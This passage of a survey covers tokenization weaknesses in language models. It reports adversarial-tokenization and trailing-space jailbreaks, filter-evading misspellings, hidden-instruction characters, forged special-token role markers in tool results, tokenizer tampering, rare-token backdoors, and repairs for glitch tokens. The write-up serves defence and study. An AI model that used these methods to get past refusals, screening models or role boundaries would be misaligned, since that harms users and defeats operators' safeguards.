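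Language models can read text fairly well when it is split into unusual tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three instruction-tuned models randomly retokenized questions from 20 benchmarks. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B 73.1%. When every word was split into single characters, the models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively. This splitting improved performance on some tasks, raising Llama's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%.

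The results above are for English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. With random retokenization, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.7% of its performance, while Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. The loss was larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when the standard and random tokenizations had nearly the same length, so longer input was not the main cause.

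Ghosh and Jyothi recommend fine-tuning on several tokenizations of each example, but the best version they report for Qwen3 8B improved accuracy without making the model less sensitive to tokenization. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on retokenized text, while the relative loss from retokenization was 8.5% before fine-tuning and 8.6% after.

A model that understands a retokenized request may also fail to refuse it. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) searched for tokenizations of harmful requests that made a helpful reply more likely, without changing the text. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for a fully relevant one. The table gives average scores on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and includes GCG, an attack that adds optimized suffixes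 to requests, for comparison.

| Model | Canonical tokenization | Adversarial tokenization | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.170 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.044 |

Scores also rose for all three models on two other sets of requests. But methods that rewrite the prompt worked better than retokenization on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, with AdvBench scores of up to 0.429 and 0.447. The retokenized requests also got past screening models more often, although the search had not targeted those models. Llama Guard missed 3.3% of the AdvBench requests with normal tokenization and 16.2% after retokenization. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 53.3%, already too high for it to be of much use, to 63.3%.

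Geh and colleagues suggest that a model learns the meaning of many word pieces from its pretraining data, while its safety training, which uses much less data, covers only canonical tokenizations. The attack therefore relies on pieces that the model understands, rather than on under-trained tokens, and a clean vocabulary still has plenty of such pieces.

The attack has limited practical reach because the attacker has to give the model token IDs instead of text. A service that accepts only text and tokenizes it on its own server blocks the attack. People who run an open model themselves can choose any tokenization, but they can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

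Attackers who can send only text can change how it is tokenized by changing the spelling. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025) describes adding letters to words so that a screening model split them differently and missed malicious input that the target model still understood. The attack worked on screening models that used BPE or the related WordPiece method, but not on those with Unigram tokenizers, which compare whole segmentations by probability. Yeung describes another text-only attack that hides instructions in characters most interfaces don't display. The tokenizer breaks these characters into byte tokens, which a clean vocabulary would still need.

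Pruning tokens from a model's vocabulary after training can create unfamiliar tokenizations because, as Ghosh and Jyothi point out, it changes how the tokenizer splits the affected text.

### Training a model to ignore the split

If retokenization works because safety training covers too few tokenizations, more varied training should help. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested this with consistency training. A frozen copy of the model reads a prompt in its canonical tokenization $\mathbf t_c$ and writes a reply $y$. The copy in training reads the same prompt in another tokenization $\mathbf t$, and the training program penalizes it for predicting the reply differently:

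$$D(\mathbf t)=\sum_j\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid \mathbf t_c,y_{<j})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid \mathbf t_c,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid \mathbf t,y_{<j})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the frozen copy and the trained copy give to each possible next token $v$. The penalty is zero if the two copies make the same predictions. Another version of the method compares the two copies' internal states at the end of the prompt instead.

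Wolf and colleagues then ran a new adversarial search against each trained version of OLMo 2 7B, using 200 harmful requests they had kept out of training. They also checked how often each version refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Consistency training on canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
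| Consistency training, matching predictions | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency training, matching internal states | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |

This is strong evidence that training can fix the weakness without changing the vocabulary, but the training data must include harmful requests. With only harmless ones, the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time.

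Consistency training also made the models more resistant to misspellings. Eight random character changes per request raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 19.5% in the model without it, while the two consistency-trained versions stayed at or below 1%. This matters more in practice than the main result, because anyone can type misspelled text.

Protection against other attacks was mixed, so a developer who blocks one attack could make another more effective. Training to match predictions made BEAST, a method that adds an optimized suffix to the request, more successful on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 4B but less successful on Llama 3.2 3B. Matching internal states made BEAST less successful on all three, but it also reduced the two smaller models' benchmark accuracy the most.

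To see what the attack changes inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from the untrained model's internal state at the end of the prompt. It recognised every harmful request in canonical form, 60.3% of those with random retokenization and 31.7% of those with an adversarial tokenization of the same length. A similar classifier for the request's topic stayed above chance. The attack seems to hide the signal for refusal while leaving much of the meaning intact.

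### Two good tokens that fail together

A partial UTF-8 token forms a valid character only when a neighboring token supplies the missing bytes. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined such tokens into pairs that form valid text but hardly ever occur. Most training text uses one script at a time, so they chose pairs that mix two, such as Hebrew and Korean.

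To rule out under-training, they ranked each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's embedding indicators and used only tokens from the better-trained half. They also made comparison pairs from complete tokens of similar rank. A pair counted as a failure only if the model could not repeat it with any of four prompts. The last column shows the failure rate when they split the same text at character boundaries instead.

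| Model | Improbable pairs | Pairs of complete tokens | Improbable pairs, split differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The test used 71 pairs for Mistral Nemo and 100 for each of the other models. The comparison pairs contain different text and may not mix scripts, so the last column is better evidence. It keeps the text the same and changes the tokenization, and failures still fall by 35% to 98% in four of the five models. If anything, the new tokenization should have been harder, because the tokenizer never produces it and the model has to copy more tokens.

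Command R is an unexplained exception. Most of its pairs combined Hebrew and Korean, but this is probably not the reason, because in Llama 3.1 the new tokenization reduced failures on 38 such pairs from 32 to 20.

Attacks that combine partial tokens would survive the removal of under-trained tokens, because the model has learned each token but not the combination. Removing all partial tokens before training would stop these attacks. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 partial tokens, about 1% of its vocabulary.

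Jang and colleagues suggest that someone could avoid action by an AI moderator by choosing a username that the moderator can't repeat, but they did not test this. Because each vocabulary has its own pairs, the pairs could also help identify a hidden model, even if its developer has removed all the glitch tokens that would otherwise identify it.

### One added space

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* describes an attack that uses an even more ordinary token, a space added at the end of the conversation template. The paper tested it on eight open model families with 100 harmful requests. Among the smaller models, the share of harmful answers rose from 3% to 100% in Vicuna, from 36% to 100% in Guanaco, from 8% to 62% in ChatGLM and from 21% to 58% in Mistral. The increases in Falcon (73% to 84%) and MPT (15% to 21%) were much smaller. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were almost unaffected.

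The paper counted an answer as harmful if it contained no typical refusal words, so nonsense could be counted as harmful. A manual check of 80 answers agreed with this method on 74, so the large increases are probably real.

A character as common as the space can have an unusual effect because BPE joins most spaces to the word that follows, so a space forms its own token only in particular places. In a sample of web text, numbers were the most common type of token after a lone space. Many of the models also began their answers with a number when the space was added, which they never did without it. The paper suggests that they were starting a list, and a reply that begins as a list is unlikely to become a refusal.

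If this explanation is right, the attack depends on the model having learned where the token usually appears. A clean vocabulary would keep the lone space token, because ordinary text uses it. Developers can protect the template from changes and train models to refuse even when the template differs slightly.

### Special tokens from strangers

Chat software uses special tokens to mark where each message begins and who wrote it. If a server converts text that spells out one of these markers into the real special token, text from a user or web page can pass for a message from someone with more authority.

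In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this attack's power comes from the tokens themselves. They gave AI agents a tool result containing forged markers and an instruction to use a harmful tool. They kept the text the same but had the tokenizer encode the markers as either special tokens or ordinary ones. For comparison, they replaced the markers with plain role labels. The table shows how often the agent obeyed in 400 test cases.

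| Model | Markers as special tokens | Markers as ordinary tokens | Plain role labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens also makes the prompt longer, so Zhan and colleagues added the same number of tokens elsewhere to test whether length alone affected the success rate. The rate changed by less than two percentage points.

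The special tokens are powerful because the model has learned them well, so removing under-trained tokens would not affect this attack. In training, special tokens occur only where a real message starts or ends, so their embeddings come to reliably signal a new message. When only those embeddings were replaced in Llama 3.1 with the embedding of the nearest ordinary token, the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time. With the average embedding of the marker's ordinary pieces, it succeeded 58.4% of the time.

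The usual defence is a tokenizer setting that encodes special tokens in untrusted text as ordinary ones. Zhan and colleagues found 67 different tokenizer configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and in 33 of them the setting missed tokens that mark tool calls and tool results. Attackers can also search for alternative markers, which brought their success rate on Llama 3.1 back up to 92.2% with the defence on, compared with 98.0% without it.

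*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports that models often treat text resembling a special token as the real token, even though the tokenizer processes it as regular text. *MetaBreak* (2025) found that inserting special tokens into sensitive expressions could prevent a screening model from recovering the expressions' meaning, while the target model still recovered it.

Special tokens can also crash the software that runs a model. Some of these tokens stand for an image or video. *Token Injection*, a talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference, showed that when a text-only request contains one, the software looks for an image that isn't there. In some programs, a single request brought down the whole server. After reports in July and August 2025, the developers of the popular serving program vLLM fixed the fault, as did Google, NVIDIA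 and Microsoft for their cloud services. The developers of four other open-source projects had not responded by the time of the talk.

Ding and colleagues found that almost no open models have the protective tokenizer setting turned on. They looked for ways to read or manipulate other users' conversations and found none. The crashes are ordinary software bugs, so they would occur no matter how well the model had learned its vocabulary.

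### Changing the tokenizer file

Someone who can edit the tokenizer's files doesn't need to find a weakness in the model. The vocabulary is usually a plain text file that maps strings to numbers, and changing an entry makes the model read or write something different from what the user sees. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives an example in which a user writes "deny" and the model receives the token for "allow".

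*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) applied this to agents that use tools. Changing one string, without changing the model's weights, was enough to redirect web addresses through an attacker's server, replace a harmless command with a destructive one, or add a hidden tool call that leaked passwords and access keys. The attack worked in three common file formats. Fine-tuning does not remove it, because fine-tuning leaves the vocabulary unchanged.

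The altered tokens were common, so a clean vocabulary would offer no protection. Common tokens suit the attacker because the model uses them predictably. NVIDIA recommends tracking tokenizer versions, checking the tokenizer file at runtime, and logging token IDs as well as text. Cleaning a finished model's vocabulary usually changes this file too, so the checks need an approved copy of the new version.

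Other parts of a model package carry similar risks. In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in nine models without training, by manipulating the tokenizer's embedding dictionary. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that a chat template can also hide a backdoor, and recommends controlling who writes the template and where it comes from.

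### Rare tokens as triggers and ownership marks

An attacker who controls part of a model's training can teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain word appears. Rare words are convenient triggers for such a backdoor because they seldom appear by accident, which also makes later fine-tuning unlikely to overwrite what the attacker taught.

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) planted rare triggers in models that other people would fine-tune for their own tasks. After fine-tuning, the models performed normally on ordinary text. In one example, adding the trigger to a negative text made the model classify it as positive with almost 100% confidence.

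A clean vocabulary would remove some convenient backdoor triggers, but an attacker could use a rare combination of common tokens instead. Searching for under-trained tokens may also miss a trigger that the attacker has already trained into the model, because that training gives the trigger a useful embedding.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a more direct test that searches a fine-tuned model's weights for signs of a trigger without running the model. The test correctly identified one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when the attacker trained the model to evade it, the test found neither of two triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time.

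Developers can also use under-trained tokens to mark their own models. *UTF* (2024) trains a model to give a chosen output when it sees certain under-trained tokens. If another model gives the same output for those tokens, it is probably a copy. The paper reports that these marks survive further fine-tuning.

Cleaning the vocabulary would affect ownership marks that rely on under-trained tokens, mainly to the owner's disadvantage. Someone who stole the model could remove those tokens and probably the mark with them. *iSeal* (2025) reports that attacks reduced the success rate of earlier ownership marks to 0%, while its own encrypted method stayed at 100%.

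### Would removing every under-trained token stop it?

| Attack or use | Tokens involved | Would a clean vocabulary stop it? | More direct protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch token that gets a string past a blocklist | Under-trained tokens | Largely | – |
| Adversarial tokenization | Ordinary word pieces | No | Accept only text; consistency training |
| Misspellings that fool a screening model | Ordinary word pieces | No | A screening model with a Unigram tokenizer |
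| Instructions in invisible characters | Byte tokens | No | Remove invisible characters from the input |
| Improbable bigrams | Trained partial UTF-8 tokens | Only if it also excludes partial tokens | Keep BPE merges within character boundaries |
| Space added to the template | A common token | No | Protect the template; train with varied templates |
| Forged messages | Well-trained special tokens, or text resembling them | No | Encode markers in untrusted text as ordinary tokens, which helps only partly |
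| Server crashes | Special tokens for images and video | No | Fix the serving software |
| Tokenizer tampering | Any token, preferably a common one | No | Check the file against an approved copy |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | Rare tokens that the attacker has trained | Sometimes, but the attacker can choose another trigger | Use weights from a trusted source |
| Ownership mark | Under-trained tokens that the owner has trained | Probably, to the owner's disadvantage | Marks that don't rely on rare tokens |

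## Can glitch tokens be repaired in a finished model?

Developers can repair most known glitch tokens in a finished model, and the method with the best published results leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning the model on glitch tokens instead can seriously damage it. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 3,000 examples of correct repetition, its score on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) also fine-tuned this model on glitch tokens, but it lost only four points, so the damage depends on how developers train the model.

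Four specialised repairs try to avoid this damage. They act at different points on a token's way through the model:

| Repair | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | Before the model | Replaces the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text |
| GlitchEdit | Embedding table | Mixes the token's embedding with those of normal tokens |
| GlitchCleaner | Later layers | Adds a small trained branch that switches on for glitch tokens |
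| GlitchProber | Later layers | Pushes abnormal values towards their normal range |

### Repairs inside the model

GlitchProber, which Zhang and colleagues built for both detection and repair, first runs a random 10% of the normal tokens through the model. It looks for neurons (single values in the feed-forward step) that behave the same way for nearly all of them. One group is active for more than 99% of the normal tokens, and another is inactive for all of them. When the model later reads a glitch token, the program changes the value $a_i$ of each such neuron:

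$$a_i\leftarrow a_i+\beta\ \text{ (should be active)},\qquad a_i\leftarrow a_i/\alpha\ \text{ (should be inactive)}.$$

Zhang and colleagues calculate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the average gap between normal and glitch tokens. They report that this repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens across five models, meaning the model could then repeat them. Using the same fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every model repaired 36.79%.

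These neurons behave alike for almost every normal token, so correcting them adds no information about which string the model is reading. The method can probably help only when the model has already recognised the string and something later interferes. It can also do harm. Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 45.3% to 41.7%, and when Fan and colleagues tested GlitchProber on Yi 6B, the model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 40.7% to 11.2%. The other four models in that test lost less than two points or improved slightly.

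GlitchEdit changes the embedding table once and needs no training. In the version that Tang and colleagues used for their comparison of repairs, it mixes the glitch token's embedding $e_g$ with those of one to ten normal neighbours. If $\bar e$ is the neighbours' average, the new embedding is roughly

$$e_g'=(1-a)\,e_g+a\,\bar e .$$

The program tries values of $a$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the original embedding if no mixture passes the behavioural tests. Editing the embedding table adds no computation at run time. But the neighbours are different strings, so the mixture can't supply the spelling of a token that the model never learned. If the input and output embeddings are tied, the edit also changes how likely the model is to output the token.

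GlitchCleaner teaches the model the right answers. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two much smaller matrices $A$ and $B$ beside it:

$$W'=W+\lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB .$$

Here $r$ is the inner dimension of the small matrices and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor (unrelated to GlitchProber's $\alpha$), both set to 4. The switch $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains any listed glitch token, which turns the branch on for every token in the prompt. Otherwise $\lambda$ is 0 and the prompt goes through the original model.

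Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88% on the five models that Zhang and colleagues had used, with almost no change in benchmark scores. But they trained the branch on the same glitch tokens and repetition prompt that they used to test it. In Llama 2 7B, the branch covers ten layers and has about 1.2 million trained parameters, or roughly 250 for each of the 4,743 glitch tokens, so it may have memorised many of the answers. This could still be useful, because the list of tokens is fixed and a developer needs the repair to work only for those. But the test gives little evidence of whether the model can use the tokens in other kinds of prompts.

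### Why deleting merge rules backfires

A developer could also delete the merge rule that produces the glitch token, which leaves the same text in smaller pieces that may be better trained. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8 27B before they designed GlitchPatch. They deleted the last merge rule of every glitch token at once, re-tokenized the whole vocabulary, and reran their repetition, spelling and counting tests.

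| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Glitch rate before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Glitch rate after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

The percentages of fixed and broken tokens are calculated from different totals. In Llama, the change fixed about 8,100 of 22,026 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 of 106,230 normal ones, so the number of glitch tokens rose by over 2,000.

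Most of the tokens that the deletion broke were not glitch tokens. In Qwen, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it as a step in building "Infrastructure". After the deletion, "Infrastructure" reached the model as three pieces and failed the tests. Deleting the rules for the smaller pieces as well made this damage worse in both models and did not consistently fix more glitch tokens. As the deletions went deeper, the share of glitch tokens fixed in Llama went from 36.8% to 33.1% and then 37.8%, while in Qwen it rose to 44.2% and then fell to 38.6%.

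Singkul (2026), in *The Vocabulary Tax*, found the same problem in work on shrinking models for phones. A common way to trim a vocabulary is to keep only the tokens that occur in a sample of the user's text. Across 22 languages and four families of BPE tokenizers, this left a median of 828 kept tokens (5.0%) unreachable, because the trimming had removed a piece needed to build them. Singkul solves this with "merge closure", which also keeps the two parts each kept token was built from, and the parts of those parts. Under merge closure, a glitch token like "rastructure" would stay in the vocabulary as long as "Infrastructure" does.

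### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch avoids this conflict by acting after the tokenizer has finished. The tokenizer forms "infrastructure" as usual, and GlitchPatch leaves it unchanged. It replaces "rastructure" only if that is still a separate token in the finished sequence. Tang and colleagues call this the first attempt to repair glitch tokens from outside the model, although Sun and colleagues had already split leftover merge tokens after tokenization in finished models. GlitchPatch adds a search for the replacement that works best for each token.

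The search begins with a graph. Every position between two bytes of the string is a point, and every normal token that spells exactly the bytes between two points is a link. Each route from the start of the string to its end is then an equivalent token sequence. Take the invented username "kixo" from the BPE example, and suppose the vocabulary also contains "ix", learned from some other word. There are five routes:

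- ki, xo
- ki, x, o
- k, ix, o
- k, i, xo
- k, i, x, o

Undoing merges can't produce the third route, because "ix" was never a step in building "kixo". On Qwen3.8 27B, GlitchPatch repaired 87.5% of glitch tokens when it could use all routes, but only 73.8% when it was limited to pieces from the merge history.

A long string can have too many routes to test on the model, so the program first ranks them with a score that takes less computation. It tests each token and each adjacent pair in three short prompts and records how often the model fails. A route's score is the sum of its tokens' failure rates, plus half the sum of its pairs' failure rates, plus 0.02 for each added token. A route may add at most eight tokens. The program then runs the full test on the eight routes with the lowest scores.

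In the full test, a route must first pass one prompt for each of the three tasks. The program then compares it with the original glitch token on twelve further prompts, four per task. These include picking the string out of a list, spelling it backwards and comparing its length with that of another string. The utility of replacing glitch token $g$ with route $p$ is

$$U(g,p)=\frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12}-2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+}-0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8},$$

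where $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of failed prompts that now succeed, $N_{\text{reg}}$ the number of successful prompts that now fail, $m_+$ the number that succeeded with the original token, and $\Delta$ the number of added tokens.

Suppose a glitch token succeeds on four of the twelve prompts. One route adds one token, fixes six of the eight failures and breaks nothing, so its utility is $0.5-0.0025\approx0.50$. Another adds three tokens and fixes all eight failures but breaks one of the four prompts that worked, so its utility is $0.667-0.5-0.0075\approx0.16$. The program picks the first route, even though it succeeds on ten prompts and the second succeeds on eleven. The length penalty is so small that it matters mostly when two routes are nearly tied.

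If the best route has a utility above 0.05, it must still pass four confirmation prompts that weren't used to rank or choose it. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the original glitch token and doesn't try the second-best route. This is sensible because if each unreliable route had a 20% chance of passing by luck, trying up to eight of them would let one through 83% of the time.

The result is a table that lists a replacement for each repairable token. At run time, the program checks each token ID in the input against this table once and swaps in any listed replacement, leaving the text identical byte for byte. In a test where one request in ten contained a listed token, responses took less than 0.1% longer on average, and the affected requests took 0.3% to 0.7% longer.

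### Comparing repair rates

Tang and colleagues compared all four repairs on ten models. They counted a token as fixed if, after the repair, it passed the repetition, spelling and counting tests with wordings that GlitchPatch had not used in its search.

| Repair | Fixed, ten models | Fixed, according to its own developers | Normal tokens broken | Longer response time | Average preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
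| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 85.10% (same test) | 0 | under 0.1% | 0.9 hours |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 86.88% | 713 | about 1% | 10.4 hours |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | – | 182 | none | 4.3 hours |
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 50.06% | 382 | about 9% | 2.2 hours |

GlitchEdit has a dash because the abstract of Tang and colleagues' August paper gives no repair rate. The abstract instead measures success by the fall in unsafe output, discussed earlier.

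Tang and colleagues, who developed GlitchPatch, ran this comparison, and GlitchCleaner and GlitchProber did much worse in it than in their own developers' tests. The choice of models explains only part of the gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, which both groups tested, Fan and colleagues report a repair rate of 95.09% for GlitchCleaner, while Tang and colleagues report 68.07%. The harder tasks don't explain the gap, because both methods' averages were slightly lower when Tang and colleagues counted only repetition (68.3% for GlitchCleaner and 22.9% for GlitchProber) than when they counted all three tasks.

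More likely, the wording of the prompts matters. A branch that has learned to answer one repetition prompt may fail when the request is phrased differently, and Fan and colleagues' test would not have revealed this. Fan and colleagues also left out unreachable tokens and those that can't be displayed, while Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary. A team configuring a rival's method may also fail to get its best results. Only a comparison by a third group could show how much this contributed.

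The ranking looks more reliable than the exact margins. GlitchPatch came first on all ten models, but its lead over GlitchCleaner ranged from 5 to 24 percentage points. GlitchEdit shares its first two authors with GlitchPatch, so the group had no obvious reason to put GlitchEdit at a disadvantage. Tang and colleagues chose GlitchPatch's settings using Qwen3.8 27B, one of the ten models, but its repair rate there was close to its average on the other nine.

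GlitchPatch may succeed because, unlike GlitchProber and GlitchEdit, it gives the model pieces whose spelling the model already knows, and models usually cope with unusual splits. However, on three models, simply replacing each glitch token with the two parts BPE had built it from fixed only 38% to 44% of them. Searching for a suitable route roughly doubled that.

Another test measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token in a natural passage. Those 32 tokens are the same before and after the repair, so a change in tokenization can't distort the comparison. GlitchPatch reduced the prediction loss by 3.8% on average, GlitchCleaner by 2.2%, GlitchEdit by 1.3% and GlitchProber by 0.5%. The repaired models therefore seem to use the string better in context, as well as copying and spelling it better. The improvement is modest, as one would expect when only one word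 in a passage changes.

GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because its table never contains them, so the model receives the same input for those tokens as before. This is convenient for a company that has already tested its model thoroughly and would have to repeat those tests after changing the weights. Breaking no tokens matters less as a measure of quality, because even GlitchCleaner broke only 713 of nearly 1.6 million normal tokens across the ten models.

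### What remains broken

The results for Qwen3.8 27B show why some of its 29,451 glitch tokens resisted repair:

| Outcome | Share of glitch tokens |
|---|---|
| Repaired | 87.5% |
| No usable equivalent sequence | 5.0% |
| Best replacement brought too little benefit | 5.6% |
| Replacement in use, but the token still failed the final test | 1.7% |
| Original token failed all twelve prompts | about 0.1% |
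| Replacement failed the confirmation prompts | about 0.1% |

The tokens without an equivalent sequence are mostly single bytes and other short units. They can't be split into smaller tokens, so this kind of repair can't fix them. Tokens with many equivalent sequences are easier to repair. GlitchPatch repaired 85% of tokens with one to three such sequences and 99% of those with more than fifty.

Only about 30 tokens failed all twelve prompts. For these tokens $m_+=0$, so the utility formula would divide by zero, and the program skips them. The model handles them worst, and an attacker might well try them first. Developers could easily extend the repair to them by dropping the middle term of the formula, since a token that fails every prompt has no working behaviour to protect.

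After the repair, Llama 3.1 8B still had 3,304 glitch tokens, or 2.6% of its vocabulary. The larger Llama 3.1 70B, which uses the same tokenizer, still had 1,423. Many of these are probably mild cases, because Tang and colleagues define a glitch token broadly.

Developers have to rebuild the table whenever they fine-tune the model or change its tokenizer. After fine-tuning, the old replacements would still spell the right text, but nobody would know whether they still helped or whether new glitch tokens had appeared. A rebuild took between 0.4 and 2.1 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors, which is a small burden for a large provider but a significant one for someone who fine-tunes many versions of an open model.

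A repair on the input side also protects only the inputs that pass through it. If a developer publishes the weights and other people run them with ordinary software, the repair is lost. It also misses tokens that the model writes itself, which enter the context for the next step without passing through the table. This hardly matters for a severely under-trained token, because the model almost never writes it. But many tokens on the broad lists are common words, and a model may well write one and then misread it. GlitchEdit doesn't have this problem, because the corrected embedding is part of the model and applies wherever the token comes from.

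### Filtering the input

The simplest protection is to reject any message that contains a known glitch token, or to delete the token from the message. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a company that can only send text to a closed model can still do it, although it can't install any of the four repairs itself.

A filter that searches for glitch tokens as strings will block far too much. If "rastructure" is on the list, the filter rejects every message containing "infrastructure", although the tokenizer would normally turn that word into a harmless token. A better filter would run the model's tokenizer first and look for the glitch token's ID, provided the tokenizer is public.

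Even a precise filter blocks legitimate text. The strings that the vulnerability scanner garak uses to test for glitch tokens include "Nitrome" (a game studio), "TextColor" (which could easily occur in a program), the Japanese name for Zeus, and a run of punctuation common in data files. A broad list would most harm people who write in languages other than English. For Llama 2 13B, it would include the German word "wurden", and a filter that rejected that word would make the model nearly useless in German.

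In Tang and colleagues' benchmark results, described earlier, the unrepaired models answered correctly in about 323 of the 489 cases for which GlitchPatch had a replacement. A filter would have thrown away all of those correct answers.

Deleting the token or inserting a space is less disruptive than rejecting the message, but it changes the text. This may be harmless in a web page that an agent only has to summarise, but in a username, file name or product code it creates the kind of copying error that the filter should prevent.

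A filter affects far fewer ordinary messages when its list of tokens is short. Land and Bartolo's list for Llama 2 7B has only 20 tokens, and hardly any ordinary message contains one. Filtering such a short list is reasonable where people can easily choose something else, for example when they register a username.

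## Can faulty tokens be kept out of the vocabulary in the first place?

Developers who build a new tokenizer can keep most under-trained tokens out of it with checks that take little compute. *Fishing for Magikarp* recommends several, and other researchers have changed BPE to discard leftover fragments. But many developers reuse an existing vocabulary, including its faulty tokens.

### The same text, prepared the same way

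The most important step is to build the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training text. GPT-NeoX, whose developers did this, had only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, and the related Pythia 6.7B had 14.

Building the tokenizer and training the model on similar documents does not prevent faulty tokens if the software prepares the text differently at different stages. In GPT-2, the tab and the carriage return (an invisible character at the end of lines in Windows files) both appear untrained. Land and Bartolo say this may mean that OpenAI normalized its training text in a way that it does not normalize users' input. Yi 9B, a Chinese model, has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as a backslash followed by "n", so some line breaks in the tokenizer's data had probably lost their backslash.

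Land and Bartolo, who both worked at the AI company Cohere, found a fault of this kind in its Command R models. Several partial UTF-8 tokens came from the English flag emoji, which contains a series of invisible characters. They traced the tokens to an open-source program that extracts text from Wikipedia and turns pictures of flags into emojis. The program now includes their correction, but other models that used its output may have the same tokens.

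### Limiting what one document can add

BPE counts every occurrence of a pair equally, which is how one file could fill several entries in StarCoder2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much each document can add to a pair's count. They only propose the idea and give no results. One simple version would be

$$n_c(a,b)=\sum_{d}\min\bigl(f_d(a,b),\,c\bigr),$$

where $f_d(a,b)$ is the number of times the pair occurs in document $d$ and $c$ is the limit.

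In the earlier example, suppose all 50 occurrences of the username "kixo" are on one page, while "kit" occurs once on each of 20 pages and "taxon" once on each of 10. With a limit of 5, the pair k + i has a count of 25 and still merges first. But ki + t now has a count of 20 and x + o only 15, so "kit" becomes a token at the second merge. "Kixo" would come last, at the seventh merge, so a vocabulary with room for four merges would not include it.

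The effect of a per-document limit depends on what counts as a document. The Reddit user behind " davidjl" wrote a great many separate posts, so a limit per post would have had almost no effect. A limit per account or per website would have worked better. A strict limit could also exclude useful words in languages or technical fields that have only a few long documents.

### Encoding and decoding every entry

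Once the vocabulary is finished, the developer can look for unreachable tokens with the round-trip test described earlier. In Google's Gemma models, the test showed that the tokenizer split up HTML tags before it could recognise the special tokens meant for them. Google released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. Yi had the same fault, and its developers advise against using the "fast" version of the tokenizer software.

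It is better to find tokenizer faults before training. If the tokenizer never produced a certain token during training, fixing the tokenizer later makes that token reachable, and the model then receives an embedding that was never trained. The unreachable emoji tokens in Command R would carry this risk.

Developers should also check that the tokenizer can represent every possible character. StarCoder2's tokenizer lacks one of the 243 bytes that valid text can contain, and replaces it with the marker for the end of a document. No character assigned so far uses that byte, so ordinary text doesn't trigger the fault, but someone could send the byte on purpose.

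### A trial run

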